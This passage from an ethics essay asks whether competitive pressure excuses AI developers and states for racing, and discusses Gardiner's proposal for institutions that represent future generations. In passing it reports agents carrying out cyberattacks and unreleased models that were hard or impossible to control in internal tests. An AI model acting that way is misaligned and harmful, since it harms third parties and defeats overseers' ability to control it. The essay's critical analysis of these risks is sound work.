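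Zarkesh argues that the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. This gives the company a reason to think badly of its rivals. He believes its leaders and employees sincerely want to do good, but thinks this makes the problem worse, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He did not recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left the company. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

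Distrust can also create the competition that companies fear. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* calls the competitive argument perversely self-fulfilling. When every company acts on it, they create the race they use to justify themselves. Much of that justification would disappear if they all ignored the argument.

Former insiders and outside critics have their own biases. Bengio admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to continue his research. He now runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and invites employees of AI developers to leave and join such efforts. LawZero has no shareholders, and Bengio says it is not in the same race, so it probably adds less competitive pressure than another company would. But he too is asking people to trust his group more than the others.

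Warnings from a company's own staff are better evidence of the overall danger than of which company is safest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key employees who had stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that the race between AI companies might end in catastrophe. Someone who thinks every developer is dangerous can conclude either that Anthropic should stop or that a careful company is needed more than ever.

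Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company has much to gain from the conclusion that it should stay ahead.

Independent evaluators working inside several companies could compare the companies' safety practices and incidents, which would give a better estimate of *d*ₒ − *d*ₛ than any company's opinion of itself. Estimating *q* and *a* requires information about the whole industry. OpenAI took a step towards providing it in November 2026 by publishing figures on how quickly its base models were improving, without any assurance that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", but adds that OpenAI may expect to benefit from speed limits based on that measure. Someone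 without a stake in the race would therefore have to choose the measure as well as read the results.

Developers could also say in advance what would change their minds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment is not enough, because Anthropic's participation could raise the risk even if safe AI is possible. In the original example, the company should stay out even though it is safer than all its rivals.

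### "Better us than China"

Governments and companies make the same argument about countries. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Marc Andreessen went further in his 2023 essay, calling Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all. In this version of the argument, *d*ₒ includes the danger of a lasting tyranny as well as that of losing control of AI.

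Suppose racing raises the chance that the United States wins the AI race from 60 to 80 per cent, Chinese leadership would add 15 percentage points to the risk of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, and both countries are equally likely to lose control of the AI. Racing then lowers the risk of tyranny by 3 points (0.20 × 15), so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 3 points to the risk of losing control. If it adds 10 points, racing is a mistake even if it guarantees an American victory, because raising the chance from 60 to 100 per cent lowers the risk of tyranny by only 6 points. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

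In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest, and grant several of its supporters' assumptions for the sake of argument. They note that if China is not planning to build AGI rapidly, the United States has no urgent need to race. Losing the race would also be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage. They think their arguments also defeat the moral case for racing. A defender could reply that a country may accept danger to itself to save others from tyranny, but racing would also endanger those others, who have not agreed to the risk.

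Faster American development may not even lengthen the American lead. Zarkesh's charge of copying refers to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese companies do this, American progress speeds them up too. Amodei also supports export controls, which could lengthen the lead by slowing China down without speeding up American companies. But China may see the controls as hostile, which would make it harder for the two countries to agree on limits.

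Chinese officials can use the same argument, because they may trust their own government to control AI and distrust American companies. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) criticised describing AI as a contest between one's own team and an opposing one, and called for a cooperative global project instead. The two governments can cooperate without being equally trustworthy. In the example, both would gain from an agreement that reduced the risk of losing control without changing who was likely to lead.

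Bengio rejects the argument outright because he thinks neither the United States nor China is prepared to build AI safely. Someone who fears Chinese rule more than he does can accept that claim and still want the United States to build it first. But they should be willing to slow down if the threat turns out to be smaller than they thought. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no working bomb programme, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

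## Whether competitive pressure excuses those who race

Developers and governments that are wrong to race may still have an excuse. An excuse, unlike a justification, leaves the act wrong but removes or reduces the agent's blame for it. If robbers force a taxi driver at gunpoint to take them to a bank, he has helped them rob it, yet few people would blame him. Those who race similarly plead that they act under duress, that they cannot change the outcome alone, that it is unfair to hold back while others gain, or that they have to defend themselves.

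### Duress

A company that slows down may lose its customers, then its investors and the researchers it needs for safety work. Shareholders can replace a cautious chief executive with a bolder one. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

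Criminal law accepts duress as a defence only under strict conditions. The threat must usually be of death or serious injury, there must be no reasonable way out, and the defendant must not have recklessly got into the situation. English law does not allow the defence for murder. These conditions also make sense morally, and AI companies meet few of them. The threat they face is commercial loss, but their actions could cost other people their lives. Their founders also entered the race knowing what it was like. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors are allowed to weigh the public interest against profit.

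Some slowing is possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused model training after its agents carried out cyberattacks. Anthropic delayed training a model by at least six weeks. Both companies are still among the leaders.

After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg heard a similar plea in the Flick case, from German industrialists who had used forced labour. It accepted the plea of necessity from four defendants, who could not safely have refused the workers the state assigned to them. It rejected the plea from Friedrich Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss because they had sought a larger production quota and prisoners of war to help meet it. AI companies have done nothing comparable, but the distinction is useful. Pressure may excuse a developer for keeping up with a reckless rival, but it is a poor excuse for one that is already ahead and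 speeds up to extend its lead.

Duress is also a weak excuse for employees who can leave. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio urged those who prioritise safety to leave, and most of them could easily find other work. An engineer whose right to live in the country depends on the job has a better excuse.

### Being unable to change the outcome alone

People cannot have a duty to do the impossible, and no single company can stop the race. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Future of Life Institute published a letter in 2023 asking every developer to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone would change who was in front without giving society a way to decide what should happen next.

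Companies that want to pause together face an obstacle in the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification, and an agreement to stop developing products looks much like one to limit output. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept an engineering association's defence that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that this risk may deter companies even from cooperation that is clearly beneficial.

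The antitrust problem is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because it depends on how companies coordinate. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, others pause work on similar models, and all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
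|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Intermediate |
| Companies sign a pausing agreement with one another | High |
| A statute requires the pause | Largely removed |

A company can therefore slow down on its own without much legal risk, and it can ask Congress to pass a law. American competition authorities have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked them to protect safety work.

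A company can also affect an outcome that it cannot guarantee. Suppose a binding agreement would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, and one company's support would make the agreement 1 percentage point more likely. In a world of eight billion people, that support would save four million lives on average (0.01 × 0.05 × 8 billion).

### The unfairness of holding back while others gain

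A company that spends six months testing its systems may lose customers to a careless rival that still shares the benefit of the testing. Many people think that a duty to contribute to a common project depends on others doing their part. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that people who do their share of helping are not required to do more when others fail to do theirs.

Murphy's principle concerns helping people, whereas a racer creates the danger. Suppose two factories pour poison into a river, and either would lose money by stopping alone. A factory that stops has a complaint against its rival, and perhaps against a government that lets the rival continue, but not against the people downstream. Unfairness between the factories therefore does not entitle either to keep poisoning the water.

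Fairness rarely removes a duty entirely, even where it limits one. Suppose restraint costs each developer $2 million if all take part and $10 million if only one does. Fairness may excuse a developer from paying the extra $8 million, but not the $2 million it would owe under a fair agreement. It could spend that much on better security or outside testing without waiting for other developers.

Competitive pressure is a better excuse for those who are behind. An agreement to freeze AI at present levels would preserve the leader's advantage, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons that others promised never to acquire. A country in second place can reasonably complain about this and ask for something in return, but the leader cannot.

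### Self-defence against a dangerous rival

Self-defence is the strongest argument a state can make for racing. A country that expects a hostile power to use superintelligence against it may have no court or police force to turn to. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" when a state's survival was at stake. Self-defence may justify racing if the danger is real and racing is a necessary and proportionate response. A state that reasonably but mistakenly believed it was in danger may still be excused.

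But self-defence mainly permits harm to an attacker, and an AI catastrophe would kill bystanders. China and the United States have about 1.75 billion people between them, so nearly four-fifths of the people a global catastrophe would kill live elsewhere. Some theories allow a defender to endanger bystanders when the stakes are high enough, but only within limits. The defence must also be likely to work, and an AI that its builders cannot control would not protect them.

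Each country can excuse its racing by pointing out that the other is racing too, but what each does to defend itself then threatens the other. Two people who draw guns in fear of each other might both be excusable, but the excuse weakens if one of them refuses a safe way for both to put the guns down. Gardiner's account of self-defence between generations likewise leaves the blame with whoever created the emergency, and the leading AI powers helped create the one they face.

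Fear can also distort a government's judgement of what is proportionate. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments might tolerate very large risks to avoid falling behind, and Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed the July statement, shares that worry.

### The argument that racing is itself the failure

The race consists of choices made by the people in it, although those who offer the four pleas describe it as something that happens to them. If each of five companies says that the speed of the other four forces it to hurry, together they have said only that all five are hurrying. On this view, competition cannot excuse the wrong because it consists of the same wrongful choices.

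Gardiner's suspicion about the prisoner's dilemma may explain why the excuse is nevertheless popular. In 2006 he suggested that describing climate change as a prisoner's dilemma suits people now alive, because it draws attention to diplomacy and scientific uncertainty, which make action look difficult, and away from what they are doing to later generations.

The usual story of the AI race leaves people out in the same way. In the table, A and B are developers with the payoffs of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the last column adds the payoffs for everyone else.

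| Choices | A | B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only A races | 4 | 1 | −50 |
| Only B races | 1 | 4 | −50 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −100 |

Racing leaves A and B each 1 worse off than mutual restraint, but the last column shows that everyone else loses 100, so the race is mainly a harm they do to others rather than a misfortune they share. Suppose new customers add 3 to the payoff of any developer that races. If both race, each now gets 5, which is better than the 3 from mutual restraint. Neither is trapped any longer, so neither can plead that competition forces it into an outcome it does not want. Racing is still wrong because everyone else still loses 100, so the trap cannot be what made it wrong.

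A and B could also solve their own problem without solving the larger one, like governments that agree on a climate treaty that protects only people alive today. AI companies might agree to prevent the accidents that frighten their customers but still accept a small chance of human extinction. Extinction would kill the developers too, but unlike most of the people they endanger, they choose the gamble and profit if it succeeds.

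Gardiner raised his point about motives only as a possibility. The prisoner's dilemma may be popular simply because economists and political scientists learn it early. People also don't always use it to defend inaction. Axios, for example, called the AI race "the classic prisoner's dilemma" in an article about employees who wanted governments to help slow it down.

### Whether this argument proves too much

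Pressure can excuse what someone does even when it comes from other people's choices. If it never did, we would have to condemn equally the taxi driver, whom the robbers chose to threaten, a poor fisherman who overfishes because everyone else does and his children are hungry, and a peaceful country that arms against an aggressor.

The world's AI developers as a group cannot use the race as an excuse, because they are the only ones in it. A single developer can truthfully say that it does not control its rivals' choices. How much this excuses the developer depends on what it did to create the competitive pressure, whether it could help reduce that pressure, and how much it gains from it. An individual fisherman, for example, did little to create the pressure to overfish and can hardly change it. The owner of a large fleet who paid politicians to block catch limits cannot use the lack of limits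 as an excuse.

This answer gives up the strongest form of the view that the race is the failure. Some racers may have a partial excuse, and a small company that joined late may have a better one than the company that set the pace. To judge an excuse, people have to look at how the racer treats the competition it complains about.

### Delegated responsibility

Gardiner uses what he calls the delegated responsibility model to answer the plea that weak global institutions leave nobody in particular to blame. In this model, the responsibilities that people delegate to institutions return to those people if the institutions fail, and stay with them if nobody ever set any up. People must then repair the institutions or build new ones.

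Gardiner's example of Albany, where the police resign and no government steps in, shows what this involves. In his 2013 reply to Jamieson, he says other citizens should first press the existing authorities to do their job and, if that is hopeless, set up new ones. They must also not obstruct good efforts to restore order, and must not profit from the disorder, for example by sending in looting parties or making deals with looters. He does not expect each citizen to pick up a rifle and patrol the streets, because such uncoordinated action would be burdensome and ineffective. It would make sense only if better solutions looked hopeless and the citizen could make a real difference.

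A company that develops frontier AI to keep it safe resembles a citizen who takes up a rifle when order breaks down. Its intentions may be good, but on Gardiner's account this is close to a last resort, and it does not replace the duty to get proper institutions working. Unlike the citizen, the company also profits from the disorder, so outsiders have reason to check whether it is really trying to restore order.

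Gardiner applies the model to individuals and the institutions they authorise, so extending it to companies is a further step. A company's executives, investors and employees keep their responsibilities as citizens when they go to work. The company also has far more power than an ordinary citizen to help or hinder a regulator. Gardiner accepts that many people will protest that others hold the power, and he thinks they may be right where those others have blocked effective institutions. A developer with lobbyists and access to the White House can hardly use that excuse.

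He also describes an insincere form of the plea, which he calls a "cunning wheeze". Powerful actors lament the situation and blame everyone else while quietly enjoying the benefits, and none of them calls loudly for new institutions.

### Four tests of a sincere plea

A racer who wants to escape competitive pressure should behave differently from one who finds it convenient. The delegated responsibility model and the four pleas suggest tests for telling the two apart.

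| Test | Why a sincere racer would pass | How an insincere one might seem to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does it seek enforceable limits? | Limits would remove the pressure | By supporting laws that are unlikely to pass |
| Does it offer to hold back if others do? | Its complaint is about holding back alone | By setting conditions that nobody can meet |
| Does it disclose the risks? | Others need the evidence to act | By publishing only what is harmless |
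| Does it avoid lobbying against rules? | It should not block its own way out | By leaving the lobbying to others |

A company can benefit from supporting a law that would hurt it. If the law would cost the company $10 billion but has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, the expected cost of supporting it is $500 million, and the company may gain more than that in reputation. Acts that require an immediate sacrifice are therefore better evidence of sincerity.

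A sincere racer may also lack an adequate excuse. Someone who sincerely regrets a 5 per cent risk to everyone's life and campaigns for a law against it still imposes that risk in the meantime. The tests help expose false excuses, but they cannot show that the pressure was great enough to excuse so much danger.

### How developers do on enforceable limits

Anthropic has the clearest record on this test. In June, Axios reported that its CEO, Amodei, said government should block dangerous AI (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of the most advanced development.

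OpenAI instead said in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The principle is sound, but a company could also use it to avoid acting until a government does. The next month, OpenAI helped shape the wording of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development.

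Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories, who asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. This is weaker than asking for a slowdown, because a signatory can support building the tools and disagree indefinitely about when to use them.

Critics suspect a commercial motive behind calls for regulation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, argues that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. A leader can gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, so asking for regulation does not prove sincerity. The content of the proposal matters more, because a law that exempted small companies and limited the leaders' fastest progress would be a poor way to protect a leader.

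### How they do on conditional restraint

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead finds it remarkable for a market leader to say this about its most profitable products. But "expect" is weaker than "promise", and the conditions are demanding. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it.

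These conditions make sense if a partial pause would let the least careful developers catch up. They also mean that Anthropic may never have to keep its word. In November Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he favours slowing it. Calling a pause infeasible is consistent with the June offer, since nobody can yet verify one. But if he also thinks a pause is undesirable, it is less clear that Anthropic would accept one it could verify.

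Later that month, Pachocki proposed a different scheme, in which each company would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Because each company would commit individually, the scheme may carry less antitrust risk than a formal agreement.

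On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks that a complete system would have to reduce. One difficulty is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

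The exchange shows that one company's openness can prompt another's within two weeks. It required both companies to give up some secrecy but not to slow down, so it is better evidence about disclosure than about restraint. Stronger evidence of restraint would be each company naming a limit and saying what it would do on reaching it.

### How they do on disclosure

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whatever its rivals did. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

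Competition still limits what outsiders learn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

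That concern is reasonable, because publishing better training methods could make the race more dangerous. But the same concern lets a company use the race as a reason to hide evidence about it. Anthropic allowed METR to say that material had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it, which is more than a company with something to hide would want disclosed. Government experts who do not work for a rival could examine the removed material in confidence.

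The public learned about another danger from anonymous staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, and employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

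An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic pointed to its training delay as an example.

Outsiders cannot check the employees' account, and the employees' fear about executives is a prediction. But if they are right about the models, delaying a release is only partial restraint. A company that withholds a dangerous model gives up some sales but can still use it to develop the next one.

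Employees who share these fears need their own excuse for staying. Bengio says they should leave. They can reply that someone has to raise the alarm from inside, which fits Gardiner's duty to repair institutions. But this excuses only those who do raise it, as the signatories of the July statement did and as Mills's sources did more cautiously.

### How they do on lobbying

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety frameworks. OpenAI asked the state's governor to treat companies as complying if they had already joined certain federal or European arrangements. OpenAI wanted to avoid overlapping rules, which is legitimate if the other arrangements are as strict as California's.

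In August 2025 a group of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The group says it wants one national framework instead of many state laws. Brockman's donations were personal, so they do not show what OpenAI wants. But any executive who says that only governments can end the race has a weaker excuse for racing if they help defeat the politicians who try to end it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

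A developer can sincerely oppose a particular bill, because some bills are badly written. But it should be able to describe an enforceable law it would support.

### States under the same tests

A government has less excuse than a company for weak rules at home, because it can bind all its companies at once. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Yet in December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the September 2026 accord with AI companies created no legally binding rules. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Fear of China might explain why a government would not slow its companies down, but not why it would let them police themselves,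 because rules on security and testing can also protect a country from its own industry.

States that race can still make a serious case that they are acting in self-defence, but a government that makes this case commits itself to looking for a way out of the race for both sides. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is a modest example. After their November meeting, however, neither government named a limit it would accept if the other did.

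In September 2025, for example, President Putin offered to keep to the central limits of the New START nuclear arms treaty for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer made Russia's restraint conditional on American restraint, as a state should if it sincerely pleads self-defence. But it did not restore the inspections that would have let each side check the other's compliance, and the United States had not formally accepted it when the treaty expired in February 2026.

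## Institutions and duties meant to stop buck-passing

If Washington had accepted Putin's offer on nuclear arms, nobody in the talks would have had the job of speaking for later generations. Gardiner calls this a governance gap. International IDEA's *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026) attributes democracies' short-term bias mainly to electoral cycles, politicians' incentives and the difficulty of working out future people's interests.

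### A constitutional convention for the future

In *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014), Gardiner proposed a way to fill the gap. His model is the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which met when the American states had a weak central government and designed the federal system that still exists.

Citizens, community groups, governments and international organisations would first call for a convention, to meet the responsibility that falls back on people when institutions fail. This temporary convention would recommend rules for creating and limiting new authority, and start the process of putting them into effect. The resulting institutions would be permanent.

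Gardiner later set out ten guidelines, which he describes in *Guidelines for a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generations* (2024) as both modest and radical. The table lists six guidelines from his earlier work.

| Guideline | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | A mandate covering a very broad range of global, long-term issues |
| Standing authority | Mainly permanent institutions, with few temporary or single-issue ones |
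| Generational representation | Separate representatives for people who will live in different periods |
| Indefinite time horizon | Representation for at least centuries ahead, and probably millennia |
| Mutual accountability | The convention and other major institutions answer to each other to some extent |
| Functional adequacy | A design that is highly likely to produce recommendations equal to the task |

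The convention could propose dividing authority, as federal countries do, instead of creating a world government, though Gardiner expects that national governments would have to accept serious limits on their own authority. He thinks smaller reforms will lead to something similar. For example, if every country gave its parliament a chamber for future generations, the chambers would still need a global forum to deal with global threats.

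### Karnein's threshold and the squandering generation

The philosopher Anja Karnein also wants reform, but she thinks a body with an open-ended mandate could lose focus, or put living people's guesses about the future ahead of the real interests of present citizens. She would limit such bodies to specific threats that meet a high threshold. A policy meets it if it would permanently force later generations to devote most of their creative energies to averting a disaster that earlier generations caused. Below that threshold, she thinks later generations can look after their own interests.

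Gardiner answers with the example of a squandering generation. It inherits a thriving society and could maintain it with very little sacrifice, but prefers to consume what its predecessors built. Suppose it inherits a well-being of 100, could pass on 100 by giving up 1, and knows that the threshold is 30. It runs down its infrastructure, pollutes its rivers and leaves its successors 35. They are much poorer but can still pursue a few projects of their own, so the threshold permits what the squandering generation did.

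He adds that confining a generation to something like a strict pandemic lockdown for no good reason would clearly be unjust, even if the lockdowns came and went and people had plenty of time to write or paint.

Gardiner suggests that squandering betrays both past and future people, but he offers no full theory of why it is wrong. Karnein could agree that it is wrong and still deny that a global body should have the power to stop it. The law, similarly, leaves many broken promises unpunished. The example is therefore better evidence of what generations owe one another than of which wrongs need a new global authority.

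### When the danger is extreme but its probability is disputed

The squanderers' successors survive, whereas an existential catastrophe would be severe enough to meet any sensible threshold. (Read literally, Karnein's test leaves out extinction, because nobody would be left to struggle with the results, but she could easily add it.) It is harder to decide how probable a catastrophe must be before the body may act.

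Karnein considers it "pretty clear" which policies may have permanently devastating effects. Gardiner replies that scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely by luck, and that research on existential risk is recent and may not keep pace with the risks. The case of AI supports Gardiner, because experts disagree so widely about the danger that someone would have to decide whether the danger had reached the threshold.

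A test that ignored probability would be too broad, because people can imagine a remote path to extinction from almost any new technology. But if the test set a minimum probability for each project, a generation could still create a serious risk through many projects that each fall below it. If the body could stop only projects with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, ten projects at 0.5 per cent each would all go ahead, and together they would create a risk of about 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰).

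A limit on total risk would close the gap, but someone would have to track every project, including new kinds. That requires the broad remit and permanent staff Gardiner wants. The design could still reflect Karnein's worry about power by giving the body wide authority to investigate and demand evidence, but letting it forbid only the gravest risks.

### Where the political will would come from

The proposal seems circular, because governments that neglect the future would have to create institutions to stop themselves from doing so. Gardiner raised the paradox of political inertia against geoengineering, but it seems to count against his own proposal too.

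His best answer is that the main fault lies in institutions rather than in indifference, so a convention would only have to channel concern that people already have. A convention is also easier to start than to finish, because people can support it before they agree on what it should recommend.

In *Motivating (or Baby-Stepping Toward) a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generation* (2019), Gardiner argues that rival proposals also face complaints about naivety, urgency and threats to democracy. That may be true, but it does not show that his own proposal can succeed. He adds that people wrongly dismissed changes such as the fall of the Berlin Wall and the peaceful end of apartheid as infeasible.

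The Philadelphia convention is a less encouraging precedent than he suggests. The states sent delegates because weak government was hurting people who already had political power. Enslaved people had no delegates, and the new constitution barred Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808. Future people would also have no delegates at a convention, and it would have to treat them much better than Philadelphia treated enslaved people. Andreas Bummel, writing for the Great Transition Initiative, thinks a global constitutional process also depends on democracy within states, which is in retreat. He suggests a parliamentary assembly at the United Nations as a first step.

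Even people who want change may hold it back. Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, describes their "moral ambivalence": they care about the climate but also value the comfort and stability of life as it is. She identifies three habits that settle the conflict in favour of the status quo:

- **Handing off:** A lecturer describes the climate crisis to students and then tells them that their generation can solve it.
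- **Reproducing the status quo:** Schools and parents train young people to fit into the institutions that cause the problem.
- **Seeing no alternative:** Officials dismiss major changes as impossible, which spares them from choosing between their values.

All three have counterparts in AI. Some developers leave the safety problem to later AI systems, engineers train newcomers to succeed in the race, and many people say powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does.

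Hourdequin wants people with influence to face their own ambivalence. Gardiner agrees with much of this but worries that such self-examination could turn them inwards or become a purity test that puts off allies. He thinks working together on reform may do more to overcome young people's alienation.

She also fears that his diagnosis could be self-fulfilling. Some of her students found it so convincing that they gave up on ethics and sided with the legal scholar David Weisbach, who thinks climate policy must rely on self-interest. Gardiner replies that Weisbach's approach would keep existing power plants running until they wore out. Yet by Weisbach's own account, those plants and other existing infrastructure would use up most of the carbon budget for just a 50% chance of staying below 2°C. The approach might also require poor countries to pay rich ones to cut emissions.

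Future people cannot pay anyone directly, but governments can borrow and leave them the debt. John Broome and Duncan Foley have proposed a World Climate Bank on roughly this principle. The safety measure described earlier costs 150 and is worth 100 to the living and 900 to future people. If the living pay 50 and leave a debt of 100, they gain 50 and future people gain 800. Gardiner objects to making future generations pay for their own protection. The scheme is unfair if the living have no right to impose the danger, but future people would still be better off with both the protection and the debt than with neither.

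### Whether a convention would come too late

Bourban would welcome a convention but thinks it would probably take too long. At present emission rates, he notes, the world would reach 1.5°C of warming in about five years. He would put national and city governments first. Governments could end fossil fuel subsidies, charge more for emissions, spend the proceeds on renewable energy and compensate poor households. Cities can cut emissions through their transport, land use and waste policies.

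Gardiner replies that such efforts have been under way for decades and have fallen far short, so urgency counts against them too. People can also pursue both approaches at once. He adds that a convention need not be slow, since the one in Philadelphia took only a few months and the states put its recommendations into effect within a few years. But there were only thirteen states, and the constitution took effect once nine had ratified it. A global body would have to persuade far more governments, and an agreement on AI could fail if even a few stayed out.

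Bourban's approach also suits climate change better than AI. Every city that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little, whatever other cities do, but a city that bans dangerous AI research achieves little if the work moves elsewhere. California is an exception, because several leading developers have their headquarters there and would find it costly to leave.

Gardiner also argues that a convention would be worthwhile even if it came too late for the climate, because other intergenerational problems will follow. This argument fails if the first danger is extinction, but it mostly holds while extinction is only a possibility. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity before the convention finishes its work, there is a 90 per cent chance that its institutions will still have later generations to protect. A danger that may arrive within a few years needs a faster remedy, but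 that is no reason to abandon the convention.

### Representatives whom nobody can vote out

Unborn people cannot dismiss a representative who serves them badly. Philosophy News' *Democracy and Future Generations* describes Karnein's worry that representatives could use future people's supposed interests to promote their own agenda, because future people can't contradict them. For example, one representative might demand faster AI development for the sake of future medicine, while another might demand a halt.

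Gardiner answers that every political institution can be biased, and that the usual remedies apply, including transparency and checks by other bodies. He suspects a double standard when people treat this risk as a decisive objection only to institutions that protect the future. He also points out that the living can overturn any arrangement that treats them unfairly, which future people cannot do.

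This last reply eases the fear that representatives of the future will oppress the present, but also shows how fragile their position would be. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 that could delay bills while it studied their long-term effects. When the commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor. Hungary set up an independent commissioner in 2007 and merged the office into that of a general ombudsman in 2012.

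Representatives of future people are easier to hold accountable on existential risk than on most subjects. People in 2300 will almost certainly want a habitable planet and freedom from permanent tyranny, even though nobody knows what kind of cities they will want. Courts can remove a guardian who steals from a child too young to complain, and auditors could similarly check whether a representative takes money from AI companies.

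### What existing bodies have achieved

Wales has one of the strongest surviving laws of this kind. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner to advise these bodies and review their conduct. Public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot overrule them.

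In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The First Minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so the Act may have influenced the decision, but nobody can say how much. The courts have been reluctant to enforce the Act. When campaigners used it to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The Act does not apply to Britain's nuclear weapons, because the UK government controls defence.

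The UN Declaration on Future Generations covers the whole world but has even less force; it is not legally binding. Governments adopted it in September 2024, promising to safeguard the needs and interests of people not yet born, and agreed to review their progress in 2028. They also took note of a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations, an idea Gardiner had already called "woefully inadequate" except perhaps as an interim measure.

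In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a standing panel of forty experts to assess the opportunities and risks of AI. The panel could help when the probabilities of those risks are disputed, and it can follow a danger as it changes, as Gardiner recommends. But it cannot tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI.

### Proposals for a binding agreement on advanced AI

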